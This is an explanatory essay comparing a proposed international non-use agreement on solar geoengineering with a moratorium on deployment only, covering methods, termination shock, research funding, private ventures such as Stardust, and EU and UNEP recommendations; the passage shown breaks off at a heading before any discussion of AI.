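# Banning research versus a moratorium on deployment only: solar geoengineering and AI

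## Solar geoengineering and the steps from computer model to use

Governments worried about a technology can stop research before anyone has built it, or allow research and ban only its use. Solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of more sunlight to cool the Earth, has attracted proposals of both kinds. An International Non-Use Agreement, published in 2022, would also restrict public funding and outdoor tests. In 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice between limiting the training of models and limiting their release.

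Many official documents call solar geoengineering "solar radiation modification", or SRM. The first papers on it date from the 1960s, and the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen brought it to wide attention in 2006. Interest has grown since because emissions are still rising, and global warming will now almost certainly pass 1.5 °C, the lower of the two limits in the Paris Agreement. Some researchers envisage using it temporarily to limit peak warming while countries cut emissions and remove carbon dioxide from the air. Others consider using it with no set end date if countries fail to do so. Solar geoengineering would not remove carbon dioxide in either case, so the oceans would continue to acidify.

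### How the two main methods would cool

Solar geoengineering would slightly increase the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, which is now about 30 per cent. In stratospheric aerosol injection, the most studied method, aircraft would release particles, or a gas that forms particles, into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 8 km up near the poles and 20 km up in the tropics. Most studies assume the aircraft would release sulphur dioxide, which turns over some weeks into fine sulphate droplets that scatter part of the incoming sunlight back to space. The method uses the stratosphere because particles typically last a year or two there, whereas rain and cloud clear them out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks.

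The evidence that this works comes from volcanoes. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere and cooled the planet by up to 0.5 °C for about a year and a half, according to Erbach's briefing for the European Parliament, *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (2026). The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) gives lower figures, about 15 million tonnes and a peak cooling of around 0.3 °C. Erbach estimates that keeping the planet 1 °C cooler would require aircraft to deliver roughly as much sulphur dioxide as Pinatubo every year. A yearly dose cools more than a single eruption because the oceans respond slowly, and a volcano's particles are gone before the oceans have fully cooled. Above 10 to 20 million tonnes a year, each extra tonne cools less because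 the droplets grow bigger, reflect less light for their weight and fall out sooner.

Marine cloud brightening would work much lower down. Vessels would spray a fine mist of seawater into the air beneath low ocean clouds, and the salt left behind would give water vapour more particles to condense on. The cloud's water would then form more and smaller droplets, which reflect more sunlight. Sulphur in ship exhaust has accidentally had a similar effect for decades, leaving bright streaks in the clouds along shipping lanes. But the salt washes out within days, and the response depends on the weather and on how clean the air already was. In some conditions, extra particles could darken a cloud. The Royal Society calculates that 1 °C of global cooling might take some 27,000 sprayers, each running continuously at 100 litres a minute. It considers the method's climate effects much less well understood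 than those of stratospheric injection.

### Termination shock and effects across borders

Carbon dioxide stays in the air centuries longer than any of these particles. About a fifth of what people emit today will still be there after 1,000 years. Solar geoengineering would therefore mask warming without addressing its cause, and somebody would have to keep replacing the particles for as long as the masking was needed, which Erbach estimates at around a century even with ambitious emissions cuts.

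If the injections stopped for good, the masked warming would return within a decade or two, more than half of it in the first ten years. This rebound is called termination shock. Its severity depends on how much warming the particles had been masking. The Royal Society finds that suddenly losing 0.4 °C or more of masking would warm the planet faster over the following decade than it has warmed in recent decades, and that some ecosystems could collapse at that pace. An interruption of a few months to a year would do little harm if the flights then resumed. A ban on use is therefore safer before use begins. Once particles have masked a substantial amount of warming, enforcing a ban abruptly would itself cause termination shock.

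A country also could not cool only itself, because stratospheric winds spread particles from a single injection site across a whole hemisphere within a few months. Two programmes with the same effect on the global average temperature can produce quite different regional climates, depending on where the particles are injected. In climate models, injecting only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, shifts tropical rainfall substantially, and countries that had no part in the decision would bear some of the consequences. Injecting at several latitudes on both sides of the equator gives a more even result in the models, but in practice this would require some international coordination. Marine cloud brightening acts more locally, but strong brightening in a few ocean regions could still disturb the weather far away and even warm some places.

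Disputes about blame would be hard to settle, because natural variation hides the effect of the particles on regional climate, possibly for decades. And as ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) notes, countries have reached no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology, or who would control it. (ARIA is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state-backed research funder.)

### Five steps from model to use

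Work on solar geoengineering can pass through five steps: computer modelling, laboratory work, small outdoor experiments, large outdoor experiments, and deployment, which means using it to change the climate. Most work so far has been computer modelling.

Modellers study solar geoengineering with the same kind of program they use to project ordinary climate change. It divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells, typically about 100 km across, and applies the laws of physics to each. Researchers simulate the same future twice, with and without added particles, and compare the results. Since 2010, an international project called the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project has had several groups run identical scenarios to reveal differences between the models. In one scenario, the modellers simulated adding 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year over the equator for fifty years and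 then stopping. Much of what researchers say about termination shock is based on runs like this. The models' weak point is that droplets form and clouds respond on scales far smaller than a cell. The programs have to approximate these processes, which is partly why the models disagree.

In the laboratory, researchers test candidate materials for the stratosphere, including calcium carbonate and titanium dioxide as alternatives to sulphate, and study droplets in cloud chambers such as the one at the University of Manchester. According to Erbach, researchers have mostly studied how an intervention would affect the climate and have paid little attention to the engineering that deployment would need. A conspicuous exception is Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-US company that is developing a complete system with a proprietary particle, equipment to disperse it at high altitude and instruments to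 monitor the result.

SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, a 2025 survey by an information service on solar geoengineering, lists only nine outdoor activities since 2008. Some did not go ahead, and only a few were unambiguously experiments meant to advance solar geoengineering. In the first, between 2008 and 2010, a Russian team led by Yuri Izrael released particles in the lower atmosphere and measured the light beneath them. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* reports that a layer 100 metres thick, with 1 to 10 milligrams of particles over each square metre, cut incoming sunlight by 1 to 10 per cent. In Australia, scientists have tested seawater sprayers that they hope will shade the Great Barrier Reef during heatwaves. One recent cloud-brightening trial raised the number of particles at the base of the clouds, but nobody has yet shown that such spraying changes the droplets or makes a cloud brighter.

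Tests that put sulphur in the stratosphere are even rarer. A project called SATAN released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide from a high-altitude balloon, and other researchers doubted that it had any scientific merit. Since 2023 a small US company, Make Sunsets, has sent up weather balloons containing sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits" for them. The company says it aims to cool the planet, which would make the launches deployment, though the quantities are far too small to have any effect. Three better-known experiments met public opposition and were cancelled.

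*A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026), published in September 2026 by the non-profit organisation Reflective, gives the clearest picture of what a serious small experiment in the stratosphere might look like. Reflective wants research to go faster, and the plan argues for outdoor work. It sets out 45 research activities, worked out backwards from the decision whether anyone could ever use stratospheric injection responsibly. In the first outdoor activity, a modified aircraft would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, once or twice in each of at least two field seasons. Instrumented aircraft and balloons would then follow the plume for two to four weeks to see how the gas mixes, how new particles form and how quickly they collide and merge. Scientists cannot learn this from volcanoes, because an aircraft leaves a narrow, concentrated plume unlike an eruption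 cloud. Reflective estimates that the release would change temperature by no more than a hundred-thousandth of a degree, and says the amount is less than 2 per cent of what the world's aircraft emit in a day.

A few weeks of observation is too short to show how particles grow and travel over their full lifetime. For that, researchers would need a cloud large enough to stand out from the stratosphere's natural background for months. Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* estimates that this would take about 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, released in one hemisphere over a season, which is 2,500 times the small release. One or two converted wide-body airliners could carry it, at roughly 250 tonnes a day. This should not change the climate, since the Ruang volcano in Indonesia released about 300,000 tonnes in 2024 without measurable effect. However, the aircraft, storage,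 dispersal systems and ground bases would be close to what deployment needs, and Reflective itself expects that a decision to go ahead would mean deployment was under serious consideration. Nobody has carried out an experiment of this size.

The division into small and large is a simplification. In *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026) describe fourteen plausible types of experiment and sort them into three phases by technical feasibility and the permissions they would need. They warn that rules written for only two sizes miss the intermediate phase, which consists of experiments that are technically possible now but would probably cross existing regulatory thresholds. Barros, an editor of the journal *AGU Advances*, summarises a 2026 proposal by Doherty and colleagues for field studies of marine cloud brightening.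 The studies would range from small to large, and scientists would watch for side effects on regional temperature and rainfall along the way.

Deployment would be hundreds of times larger still. The Royal Society cites an estimate that 1 °C of cooling would take 1,800 flights a day, each carrying 15 tonnes, or almost 10 million tonnes a year. London's Heathrow airport handles around 650 take-offs a day. The difference between that tonnage and Erbach's figure of one Pinatubo eruption a year gives some idea of how uncertain the required dose is. Existing large aircraft can reach the stratosphere only at high latitudes, where the particles fall out sooner, and Erbach expects purpose-built aircraft to take about a decade to develop. Deployment would cost tens of billions of dollars a year for each degree of cooling, which several governments could afford, though none has tried it.

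### Who pays for the research

Funding for this work has grown quickly from very little. *Solar Radiation Modification*, a 2025 note by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), puts it at about US$35 million in 2010–2014 and over US$110 million in 2020–2024, with more than 98 per cent going to institutions in high-income countries. UNEP adapted its chart from data that SRM360 has since updated. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) counts US$19.1 million in 2011–2015 and US$214 million in 2021–2025, with another US$154 million already committed from 2026 onwards. The newer count is lower for the early years and higher for the recent ones, so the growth rate depends a good deal on the starting figure.

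SRM360's finding that funding in 2021–2025 was eleven times that of a decade earlier also depends on one company, Stardust, which raised US$15 million in 2023 and US$60 million in 2025. Without Stardust, funding would be about seven times the earlier level. Sanborn and Sapinski (2026), critics of the technology who worry that private money is outpacing democratic debate, describe a similar trend, with funding rising more than tenfold between 2020 and 2025. The head of Reflective is on SRM360's board.

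Through 2025, philanthropists supplied 38 per cent of the total, governments 33 per cent and commercial investors 29 per cent. Organisations in the Global North received 97 per cent. Erbach cites an estimate that solar geoengineering gets less than 0.1 per cent of all funding for climate research.

The United Kingdom accounts for 94 per cent of all government money committed to solar geoengineering from 2026 onwards. Most of its contribution comes through ARIA, whose programme *Exploring Climate Cooling* has a budget of £56.8 million and supports 22 research teams. SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* notes that ARIA has not yet allocated the whole sum, and that some projects, such as thickening sea ice, are at the edge of the field. Much of the portfolio is modelling, indoor and desk research, and ARIA also funds studies of ethics, governance and public opinion.

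ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes five outdoor experiments. The first began in January 2026 in northern Canada, where a team pumps seawater onto Arctic ice in winter so that it freezes and thickens the sheet. Two teams, one in Britain and one at the Great Barrier Reef, plan to spray seawater and look for an effect on clouds; the British spraying would not begin before 2028. The fourth experiment, if approved, would use drones to electrically charge a patch of fog about the size of a football field in Britain in the winter of 2027. In the fifth, a glider will carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere in a container and bring them back for analysis. ARIA gives no date for the flight, which may start from Britain or another country. Each experiment needs a published environmental assessment and a review by an independent committee before it can begin, and its effects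 must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. ARIA says it funds neither deployment nor research to facilitate it, and none of the five experiments will release material into the stratosphere.

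## What the non-use agreement would prohibit

A government that signed the International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering would have to withdraw public money from work like ARIA's and ban outdoor tests on its own territory, however small. The agreement is still a proposal. Frank Biermann, who studies environmental governance at Utrecht University, published it with fifteen co-authors in January 2022. *Solar geoengineering* (Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, 2022) lists five commitments for governments to make, and an accompanying open letter, *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, repeats them almost word for word. The letter's first 63 signatories started a campaign called Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which now has more than 640 scholars as supporters.

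Biermann and colleagues base their case on who would control deployment. Somebody would have to decide where to inject particles, how far to cool the planet and for how long, and who should pay for any harm. They argue that the most vulnerable countries would need a veto over those decisions, and that the countries able to build the technology would be unlikely to grant one. The UN General Assembly cannot make binding decisions, and the Security Council cannot act against its own five permanent members. Biermann and colleagues conclude that no existing body could run a planetary programme fairly, so governments should restrict the technology before anyone has developed it. They also fear that research will build momentum towards use. The campaign's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026) adds that better models and more experiments cannot settle a dispute about power.

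### The five commitments

The commitment on public funding would bar national agencies from supporting the development of solar geoengineering technologies, at home or through international institutions. It could apply at any of the five steps from computer model to deployment, depending on what a government counts as development. It would bind only governments, so philanthropists and investors, who supplied two-thirds of the money through 2025 by SRM360's count, could continue funding the field. Because Britain accounts for nearly all the government money committed from 2026 onwards, the field would lose little of that money unless Britain signed.

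The ban on outdoor experiments goes further, because it applies to everyone in a signatory's territory, whoever is paying. It covers experiments of any size, but not modelling, laboratory work or tests in countries that have not signed. Neither the article nor the letter defines an outdoor experiment, so a government would have to decide, for example, whether ARIA's glider flight counts, since the mineral dust would never leave its container.

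Signatories would also refuse patents on solar geoengineering technologies, including supporting ones such as converting aircraft to release aerosols. This rule would bind patent offices but would not prohibit any of the work. A company could still develop a particle and keep the recipe secret or seek patents in other countries, but it would lose one way of making money from it. Secrecy might increase, because patent applicants have to publish how their inventions work.

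Governments would promise not to deploy technologies "if developed by third parties", which is oddly narrow wording. This would stop a country that had given up its own development from buying a finished system elsewhere. Biermann and colleagues add that signatories would assure one another that they would neither develop nor deploy the technology, so the promise presumably also covers systems that signatories develop themselves. The promise still binds only governments, and a company such as Make Sunsets could deny that its balloon launches are experiments, so a treaty would need a further clause to be sure of stopping it.

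Under the last commitment, governments would object whenever an international institution treated planetary solar geoengineering as a policy option, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. The commitment binds diplomats and prohibits none of the five steps. Biermann and colleagues expect that the European Union, the African Union and a few other developing countries could together make voting majorities achievable, and so keep the technology out of formal climate agreements. Scientists could still publish their results, though fewer might study a subject that governments were trying to keep out of the IPCC's reports.

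Countries that did not join the agreement would have no obligations under it. In *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreement(s) on Solar Geoengineering*, VanDeveer, Biermann and colleagues argue that a norm can spread without them, starting from civil society, a regional group or a small club of states. They point out that the United States never ratified the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, yet its landmine policy grew stricter over time. But landmines had already maimed many people when that campaign began. Campaigners against solar geoengineering can point only to predicted harms, and may find it harder to put the same pressure on a government that refuses to join.

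### Whether this is a research ban

The article and the letter both state that the agreement would not prohibit "atmospheric or climate research as such", but neither gives a similar assurance for research on solar geoengineering. Biermann and colleagues also hope to discourage research that the agreement would not prohibit. They write that declarations of non-use would by themselves "reduce incentives for further research and technology development", and they expect the technology to become unattractive to any serious research group, even in countries that do not sign at first.

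Readers disagreed from the start about what the campaign wanted. The University of Sydney, in *Experts call for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2022), described the letter as a call for "a ban on research", even though one of the article's co-authors directs an institute there. Parson, Buck and colleagues, in *Toward an evidence-informed, responsible, and inclusive debate on solar geoengineering* (2024), described the funding commitment as a refusal to fund solar geoengineering research, but its original wording is "the development of technologies". They object that rejecting public research in advance would deprive future policymakers of knowledge they need to limit climate risks safely and fairly. That knowledge could also help policymakers decide to reject the technology. The paper proposes instead that research and deployment be governed separately.

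Biermann had answered much the same objection in early 2022, in a blog post also called *Solar Geoengineering* that replied to an essay by Holly Buck, one of that paper's co-authors. He insists there that the letter would prohibit no research apart from outdoor experiments, and calls it "very moderate" because many signatories had earlier suggested broader bans. But he also explains that it asks governments to reserve all public research funding, including military funding, for decarbonisation and to spend none on planetary solar geoengineering. He sees this as a decision about taxpayers' money that has nothing to do with academic freedom. His account therefore supports the critics' reading on public funding. A university group that modelled solar geoengineering with a government grant would lose the grant, although nobody would forbid the work.

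Duncan McLaren, a climate policy researcher, signed the letter but found it ambiguous. In a 2023 Legal Planet post, *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?*, he describes how it divided his colleagues. Some researchers fear a ban on at least publicly funded research, while some of the agreement's more vocal supporters want governments to defund or tightly regulate all of it. McLaren believes legitimate research could continue. He cites the international rules on ocean fertilisation (adding nutrients such as iron to the sea so that plankton take up more carbon). Those rules halt commercial projects but make exceptions for scientific research.

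A reader replied that no climate scientist would spend time on work that public bodies could not help develop and the IPCC could not assess. McLaren conceded that the text left much open, including where research ends and development begins, and when an assessment of possible impacts becomes an assessment of a policy option. He offered no easy answer but promised to keep pressing the organisers for one.

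Biermann had left the boundary between permitted and prohibited research to governments, parliaments and regulators, and the agreement's proponents have since clarified it only partly. In *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering*, a study of legal precedents, Gupta, Biermann and colleagues (2024) write that modelling "could continue, depending on the level of restrictions that governments choose to apply", so governments could also choose to restrict it. In 2026 the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign described its target as the "development pathway" that turns research into a deployed technology, and warned against using the word "research" to legitimise risky ventures.

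The campaigners often point out that bans on chemical and biological weapons have not held back chemistry, biology or medicine. That is a fair answer to climate scientists who worry about their own field. It should reassure solar geoengineering researchers much less, because they are the equivalent of the weapons researchers. Gupta and colleagues themselves suggest the ban on research aimed at producing chemical weapons as a possible model.

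Taken literally, the five commitments would ban outdoor research and end public funding for developing the technology, but leave modelling and laboratory work lawful, so the proposal is not a ban on all research. But a government that followed Biermann's account of the funding commitment would stop funding any research on planetary solar geoengineering, and the authors hope that private funders would stop too.

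### Dual use, local methods and duration

Much of what scientists would need to know about solar geoengineering is also useful for other purposes. A study of how volcanic particles grow and fall out of the stratosphere, for example, improves ordinary climate projections. Biermann and colleagues think such dual-use research would cause few problems, because a government could recognise the projects it meant to stop if scientists declared their purpose, for instance in a grant application, or if the projects needed a public licence. Their example is SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment that was to begin with a test over Sweden in 2021.

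Funders can easily check a project's declared purpose, but researchers can easily change it. A team that wanted to study particles in the stratosphere could present its project as research on volcanoes or aircraft exhaust, and the same measurements would then qualify for public money. The licensing test works only where the law already requires a licence, and nobody needs one to run a climate model. Both tests would work best against researchers who are open about their aims. To strengthen them, Gupta and colleagues suggest an international register of permitted research, including privately funded projects, and case-by-case assessment of proposals, similar to the process for ocean fertilisation. They also discuss inspections, and note that inspectors would need to be able to distinguish restricted work from permitted work.

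The proposed agreement targets planetary-scale methods and would allow exceptions for local ones, such as techniques that make a limited area of the Earth's surface more reflective and pose little risk elsewhere. White roofs would clearly qualify, and ARIA's attempt to thicken Arctic sea ice might. Gupta and colleagues suggest that governments could also exempt local applications such as those proposed to protect the Great Barrier Reef, while still requiring transparency. However, scientists could learn from a local cloud-brightening trial how to brighten clouds over a much larger area, and none of the proposals explains how to treat such a test.

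Biermann and colleagues also leave open whether the agreement should be permanent or temporary. McLaren would prefer a moratorium, which would give countries time to discuss whether fair governance is possible. He notes that scholars disagree about this, although he concluded in his doctoral research that deploying solar geoengineering justly is infeasible in the present global economy. Gupta and colleagues mention the ban on mining in Antarctica, which countries can modify after 50 years under strict conditions.

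Even a temporary non-use agreement would differ from a moratorium on deployment, because it would also stop outdoor experiments and public funding while it lasted. When deciding whether to renew it, countries would have to rely on modelling, laboratory work, observations of volcanoes and any work others had done outside the agreement.

### Four cases

The table applies the five commitments to four projects in a country that has signed.

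| Project | Public funding | Outdoor experiments | Patents | Deployment | International institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-model run of solar geoengineering | Disputed | No effect | No effect | No effect | Government objects if the IPCC treats the result as a policy option |
| Cloud-chamber test | Depends on the purpose | No effect | No patent on a sprayer for solar geoengineering | No effect | As for the model run |
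| Balloon release of a kilogram of particles | No public money | Ban applies, whoever pays | No patent on the release equipment | No effect | As for the model run |
| Privately funded particle | No effect | Ban applies once the company tests outdoors | No patent on the particle | Government may not deploy it | Government opposes its acceptance as a policy option |

The model run is disputed because it develops no technology. The 2022 wording arguably permits a public grant for a university to simulate the release of 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, but Biermann's explanation of that wording would rule it out. A government could fund a cloud-chamber experiment on how droplets form in ordinary sea air, but not one that uses the same chamber to compare salt particles to design a sprayer. If a foundation paid, both the model run and the sprayer experiment could go ahead.

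The balloon release is the clearest case. It involves a kilogram of material, one ten-thousandth of the smaller release that Reflective proposes, yet the ban would apply equally to both. The team could avoid the ban only by finding private money and moving to a country outside the agreement. The particle's developers would not need to move until they wanted to test it outdoors, and one company has already made considerable progress under similar conditions.

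### Stardust and private money

Stardust Solutions announced in October 2025 that it had raised US$60 million for its injection system. According to Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*, the company aimed to have the system ready by 2030 and wanted to patent its particle. Its chief executive promised not to deploy the system until governments authorised it. Hiar and Mathiesen (2025), in *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*, call this the largest funding round so far for any company that aims to cool the Earth by spraying particles. They also report that the company planned to test the particles inside an aircraft flying through the stratosphere in April 2026. Like ARIA's glider, that test might fall outside a ban on outdoor experiments. Poulin (2026), in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, says it is unclear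 whether Stardust has tested anything outdoors or will do so.

In April 2026 Stardust published a voluntary code of conduct for its research and a white paper on safety. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) describes them as an effort to calm concern about commercial interests in a field with few rules. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) notes that researchers were still criticising Stardust for not disclosing what its particle was made of. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, promised to disclose this and to invite independent checks, in a statement reproduced in *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* (Irvine, 2026).

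Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particle was revealed in May to be silica, the main ingredient of sand. The company released six studies that it plans to have peer-reviewed (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). It hopes to earn billions from cooling the planet. It wants governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

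None of the five commitments would have prevented the fundraising, the laboratory work or the studies. They would affect Stardust later, mainly as a business. Signatories would refuse to grant it patents and forbid outdoor tests on their territory. They would also have promised not to deploy systems developed by third parties, including Stardust's. The company would have to find customers among countries that had not signed, although a single large government might be enough.

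Biermann and colleagues expected declarations of non-use to deter private funders. Private investment has grown since 2022, but governments have not yet made such a joint declaration, so its effect is untested. Mike Hulme, a geographer who contributes to the campaign, observes in *Solar geoengineering for profit* (2025) that the investment in Stardust dismayed advocates of solar geoengineering, and asks why it surprised them. A supporter of public research could instead see the investment as a reason for governments to keep funding the subject. If they stopped, companies would do a larger share of the work, and regulators would have fewer independent experts to check the companies' claims. Private interest shows no sign of fading. In November 2026, Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* described a private gathering of researchers, advocates and funders.

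A treaty could close the gap. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it might require each state to outlaw private development, following the Basel Convention on trade in hazardous waste, which requires governments to regulate private companies. It might also place duties directly on companies. Governments could restrict recognisable equipment, such as specialised high-altitude aircraft, and punish violations with fines or criminal penalties. These measures would go well beyond the five commitments. If they covered Stardust's laboratory, the agreement would come much closer to the research ban that its authors say they are not proposing.

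### Official support and existing bans

The German Environment Agency has also called for a strong international non-use agreement. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering criticises the agency's report in *The Limits of Prohibition in SRM Governance*. By its account, the agency argues that solar geoengineering is not a form of climate action and warns against diverting money from emission cuts and adaptation to research on it. The agency's endorsement is not wholly independent, because Dirk Messner, a co-author of the 2022 article, and Dana Ruddigkeit, a co-author of the legal study, both listed the agency as their affiliation.

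In the passages that the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign cites, the Advisory Committee of the UN Human Rights Council found that new technologies for climate protection can interfere with human rights and put frontline communities, including Indigenous Peoples, at risk. That finding is limited enough that a government could accept it and still permit research under strict safeguards. African environment ministers have asked for a global non-use mechanism.

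Gupta and colleagues cite an existing international restriction, a decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity that geoengineering must not take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks have been considered. The decision exempts small research studies in controlled settings, and the campaign calls it a de facto moratorium. Mexico and two US states have announced or adopted bans.

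In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would not permit solar geoengineering experiments, after Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide there in 2022 without the government's knowledge or consent. VanDeveer and colleagues describe the measure as an immediate national ban on experiments, while Poulin describes it as an announced intention to ban deployment.

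The Mexican government's action, whatever its legal form, did not stop Make Sunsets, which moved its launches to Nevada and California and was still sending up balloons in February 2026. The company told the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2025 that it had released a total of about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide. Lack of money may yet end the launches. Kloosterman reported in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* in December 2026 that the company had 13 months of cash left.

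In the United States, Poulin lists 44 state measures up to October 2025, only four of which had become law. Poulin classifies Tennessee's 2024 law and Florida's 2025 law, both aimed at stratospheric aerosol injection, as bans on deployment. The laws in Nevada and New Mexico restrict research on cloud seeding, which is usually used to produce rain. Among the bills, only those in Maine and Texas would have banned research as well as use. Much of this legislation grew out of a conspiracy theory that aircraft trails contain toxic chemicals, which has little to do with the campaign's concerns about global fairness.

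Poulin thinks it is too early to say whether the state bans will protect vulnerable people or merely suppress research that could help governments write better rules. The best-known cancellations of experiments had causes other than these bans. Harvard's researchers called off their test flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups objected, and they abandoned the project in 2024. The city council of Alameda, California, learned from a newspaper about a University of Washington test of a seawater sprayer on a retired aircraft carrier, and voted that same year to halt it.

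## What a moratorium on deployment would prohibit

A government can also allow research and forbid only deployment. The fullest official proposal of this kind is *Solar Radiation Modification*, an opinion that the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published on 9 December 2024. The seven advisers want a moratorium on deployment and on large outdoor experiments. They also want public funding for research, including small outdoor tests that a non-use agreement would ban.

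### The European Commission's scientific advisers

In 2023, Frans Timmermans, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, asked the advisers how the EU should handle the risks and opportunities of researching and possibly deploying solar geoengineering. Twenty experts with differing views on the technology reviewed the evidence for them. One was Aarti Gupta, a co-initiator of the campaign for a non-use agreement, according to Climate Home News' *EU should push for global deal to curb solar geoengineering, advisors say*. The advisers then drew up five recommendations, which their deputy chair, Nebojša Nakićenović, presented at a webinar in March 2025.

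The first recommendation is to keep emission cuts and adaptation as the highest priorities, so that any overshoot of the temperature limits stays small. Supporters of a non-use agreement would agree.

The second is an EU-wide moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering "as a measure for offsetting climate warming". The advisers found too little evidence that the technology would avert dangerous climate change, and judged that deploying it under such deep uncertainty would conflict with the precautionary and do-no-harm principles. Under this wording, whether a release counts as deployment depends on its purpose. Make Sunsets, which says it launches balloons to cool the planet, would break the moratorium if it moved to the EU, however little sulphur dioxide it released, but a scientist could release the same amount to study how particles form.

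Third, the advisers want the EU to negotiate a global agreement under the UN and argue for non-deployment "in the foreseeable future". The treaty would exempt limited outdoor research, but scientists would need a permit, and the permitting authority would have to consider social, economic and cultural effects as well as environmental risks. The treaty would also address military use. In climate negotiations, the EU would oppose "cooling credits". It would also invest in satellites and other instruments that could detect undeclared deployment anywhere in the world.

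This recommendation will be the hardest to carry out. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, governments could not even agree on Switzerland's proposal to set up an expert group on the subject. Erbach notes that it is unclear which international organisation should develop the rules. In SRM360's *The European Commission Receives Recommendations on SRM*, Matthias Honegger of the Centre for Future Generations argues that a decision not to use the technology would lack credibility unless countries monitored it jointly.

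The advisers' fourth recommendation is about research, which they believe is the only way to reduce the uncertainty. They think the public should help pay for it, as long as the money does not come out of research on cutting emissions or adapting to climate change. They recommend clear ethical requirements for all projects, public or private, and guidelines for outdoor ones. A second moratorium would cover large outdoor experiments, meaning those that risk significant harm across borders.

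These rules go further than the non-use agreement in one respect. The advisers would hold Stardust's laboratory work to ethical standards, while the agreement's five commitments would not restrict it. But the advisers' recommendations would not stop a company from designing aircraft, patenting a particle or raising money. It could build a complete system in Europe during the moratorium, as long as it did not use the system or test it on a large scale.

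The advisers want the EU to reassess the evidence every five to ten years and set up citizens' assemblies on the subject. They also suggest supporting scientists who take part in intergovernmental assessments. The non-use campaign, by contrast, wants governments to object when such assessments treat the technology as a policy option.

Gupta told Climate Home News that the recommendations went in the right direction, but she was wary of outdoor research even with strong guardrails. Honegger worried instead about too little research. He thought the EU's failure to fund it had already weakened the EU's ability to shape international rules.

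### The ethics group's stricter moratorium

The advisers published their opinion jointly with one from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which also advises the Commission. In *Solar Radiation Modification: Ethical perspectives* (2024), the ethics group recommends a moratorium on any experiment or use that could have effects beyond the place where it happens. The moratorium would begin in the EU, and a treaty could later extend it worldwide, with penalties for countries that broke the rules.

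The ethics group also says the moratorium could be suspended only if research produced "solid and robust scientific proof on the feasibility, need, safety and security" of deployment and there was a collective decision to go ahead. Need is an unusual requirement because it depends on how fast countries cut emissions as well as on the technology. A safe and effective system would still fail the test if emission cuts were enough on their own.

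The group is much less enthusiastic about the research that might supply this proof. It says that if Europe funds such research "at all", funders should favour societal, ecological and ethical questions over technical feasibility. But feasibility is one of the four things somebody would have to prove, so if European funders followed this advice, the proof would probably have to come from other countries or from companies.

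The ethics group also asks member states to prevent research from becoming a lucrative business, except for work on detecting unauthorised deployment. It asks the Commission to work with the European Patent Organisation so that patents do not help create a market. On money and patents, the group is therefore closer to the non-use agreement than to the scientific advisers, although it would allow small outdoor experiments that passed vetting.

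The group also asks countries to treat large-scale deployment as a breach of the Paris Agreement. It concedes in a footnote that no article of the agreement explicitly bans solar geoengineering, so a country accused of a breach would have a reasonable defence.

### What UNEP's expert panel recommended in 2023

Nine scientists convened by the UN Environment Programme reached a milder conclusion in *One Atmosphere* (2023) and did not recommend a moratorium. They found that large-scale deployment was "not warranted at present" and that nobody had fully assessed it. They added in the executive summary that deployment in the near or medium term would be unwise, but that this view might change if climate action remained insufficient.

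The panel unanimously recommended a regular international scientific review, an exploration of possible governance for outdoor experiments and deployment, broader rules for the stratosphere, and a more inclusive global conversation. The stratospheric rules might cover rocket launches as well as particle injection.

The panel wanted indoor research to continue and, to protect academic freedom, proposed nothing stricter than normal research principles and voluntary codes of conduct. Its members judged the risks of outdoor experiments differently and could not agree on whether governments should impose rules on small tests. They set out arguments for and against such tests but recommended neither a programme of experiments nor a ban. They generally agreed that governance of large-scale deployment would be valuable, but differed on whether to impose it.

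Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, was sterner in her foreword, writing that some scientists and companies were accelerating towards deployment without fully understanding the implications, contrary to the precautionary principle. UNEP nevertheless emphasised in a press release, *Expert panel finds many questions on solar radiation modification* (2023), that far more research is needed before anyone considers deployment.

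The panel also gives some reason to think countries could police a ban on use. It expects satellites, financial records and intercepted communications would immediately reveal the planes or ships of a large programme. Detecting the programme's effect on regional temperature and rainfall could take more than a decade if deployment were gradual.

### UNEP's working paper of 2026

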